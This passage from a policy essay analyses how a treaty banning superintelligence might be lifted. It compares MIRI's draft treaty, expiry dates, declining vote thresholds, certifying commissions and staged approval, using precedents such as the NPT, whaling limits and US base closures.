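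Without a certifier, either side could exploit the wording. Opponents could treat any remaining dissent as proof of no consensus. A government that wanted to build could appoint a friendly panel, commission a favourable poll and announce that it had met both conditions. If the ban were well enforced, opponents would have the easier task, since they would need to block only one of the two conditions.

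### How MIRI's halt could end

MIRI's proposed halt has more specific goals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in controlling AI and had established a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Lifting the restrictions would also require strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power, but the paper does not list public consent as a condition.

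A years-long record of success is easier to check than a consensus. But MIRI itself points out that a good record with weaker systems might not carry over to stronger ones, because the hardest problems may appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure.

These conditions are suggestions in the accompanying paper, and the draft treaty's articles on revision and duration contain no test for ending the halt. The treaty would last indefinitely, and the United States and China, as the first members of its Executive Council, would both have to agree to any amendment. Either government could therefore keep the halt in force after researchers had met every condition. The two together could also end it before researchers had met any, without the other members' consent. A review conference would meet every three years but couldn't amend the treaty.

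The restrictions could also be loosened more quietly. Under MIRI's proposal, the treaty's technical body could change most definitions, including the limits on computing power, unless the Council vetoed the change. If the evidence improved and neither government objected, the body could raise the limits step by step. In an emergency, its director alone could change the most important ones for up to thirty days. Lifting the prohibition on superintelligence itself would still require an amendment.

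MIRI tries to stop countries from avoiding a ban by leaving the treaty, as whaling countries did, by requiring any country that leaves to give up its large chip clusters. But it is hard to see who could force the United States or China to comply. *Article XV*, an earlier draft on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that treaties of unlimited duration sometimes end when a party leaves. In 2019, the United States withdrew from a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, citing Russian violations, and Russia later abandoned the treaty's limits too.

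Fear could also end the halt. MIRI acknowledges that leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves. If they abandoned it, they would be going ahead because enforcement had failed, whether or not the technology was safe.

### Expiry dates and who gains from them

An expiry date stops a ban from continuing just because nobody acts, but it also lets a ban end for the same reason. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years. Polls in 2004 found that about two-thirds of Americans wanted to keep the ban, but Congress never renewed it, and it lapsed that September. Opponents could end the ban without winning a repeal vote, as long as no renewal passed.

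If a ban on superintelligence lapsed unless 67 of 100 delegates renewed it, any 34 who wanted to build could reject every compromise and wait. If renewal required only a simple majority, they would need 50 delegates to block it. Developers could spend the ban's final years buying chips and start building the day it ended. This could be extremely dangerous if the ban expired during a war or a political crisis, when governments had little time to negotiate a renewal.

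A deadline favours whoever prefers the fallback, meaning what happens if nobody agrees in time, to any available deal. One remedy is to choose a fallback that everybody dislikes. The US Congress tried this in 2011 by scheduling automatic spending cuts that both parties disliked. They still failed to agree on a budget plan, and the cuts took effect in March 2013. A better remedy might be a compromise fallback, such as allowing a single supervised project when the ban expires instead of letting anyone build. Builders would then gain less by stalling, though someone who considers any launch unacceptable would still object.

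### Scheduled votes and falling thresholds

Scheduled votes keep the question on the agenda, and the ban stays in place if a vote fails. Voting repeatedly is risky, though a high threshold for lifting the ban would limit that risk. The votes may also achieve little. The Whaling Commission was supposed to "consider" new limits by 1990, and its members could do that without ever changing the limits.

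The options put to a vote also matter. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to meet after 25 years and decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. They could not choose to end it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so they never had to vote on extending it again. Delegates reviewing a ban on superintelligence could also extend it indefinitely, and later generations would lose the regular vote that was supposed to protect them.

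A permanent veto is less likely if the share of votes needed to lift the ban falls over time. Suppose it starts at 90% and drops by five points every five years. If 60% of delegates steadily favour a launch, they will win after thirty years without persuading anybody else. This limits how long a minority can hold out, but it also gives the majority a reason to stop bargaining and wait.

The Catholic Church tried something like this in 1996, when Pope John Paul II changed the rules for electing a pope so that, after about thirty inconclusive ballots, the cardinals could replace the two-thirds requirement with a simple majority. Critics noticed that a bare majority could refuse every compromise candidate until the threshold could be lowered. Benedict XVI restored the two-thirds rule in 2007, before any election had lasted long enough to test the change.

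With superintelligence, another problem is that a falling threshold would drop even if safety research had made no progress. Governments could agree to let it fall only after an independent panel confirmed that the risk was lower. But then anyone who controlled the panel could stop the threshold from falling.

### Delegated certification and approval in stages

Governments could instead agree in advance that the ban would end when a named body certified that the conditions had been met, unless a large majority of governments objected. The US Congress used a similar method to close military bases. It had found closing them almost impossible because members defended the bases in their own districts, so from 1988 it let independent commissions draw up lists of closures that took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list. Five rounds of this process closed hundreds of installations.

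This makes deadlock favour the certifier's recommendation and moves the political fight to the choice of certifiers, whom the public can't vote out. Legislators who left military base closures to a commission had already accepted that some bases should close, and mainly wanted to avoid the blame for choosing them. People who reject superintelligence altogether would have no reason to accept such a commission's verdict. A base closed by mistake can also reopen, while a decision to build superintelligence may not be reversible.

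Approval in stages would make any one decision less critical. A regulator could permit slightly more capable systems, watch them for several years, and tighten the limits again if they misbehaved. Each stage would provide evidence for the next decision, but it would also give developers better tools and more experience, so a country that broke the ban would need less time to build superintelligence.

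Staging could also weaken the public's control. At each step, voters might hear that the next system was only a little more powerful than one they had already accepted, and they could reach superintelligence without ever voting on it. A regulator could reserve the last step for a separate decision, but it would have to know which step was the last. Experience with earlier systems would help, but it may be a limited guide because people could still switch those systems off.
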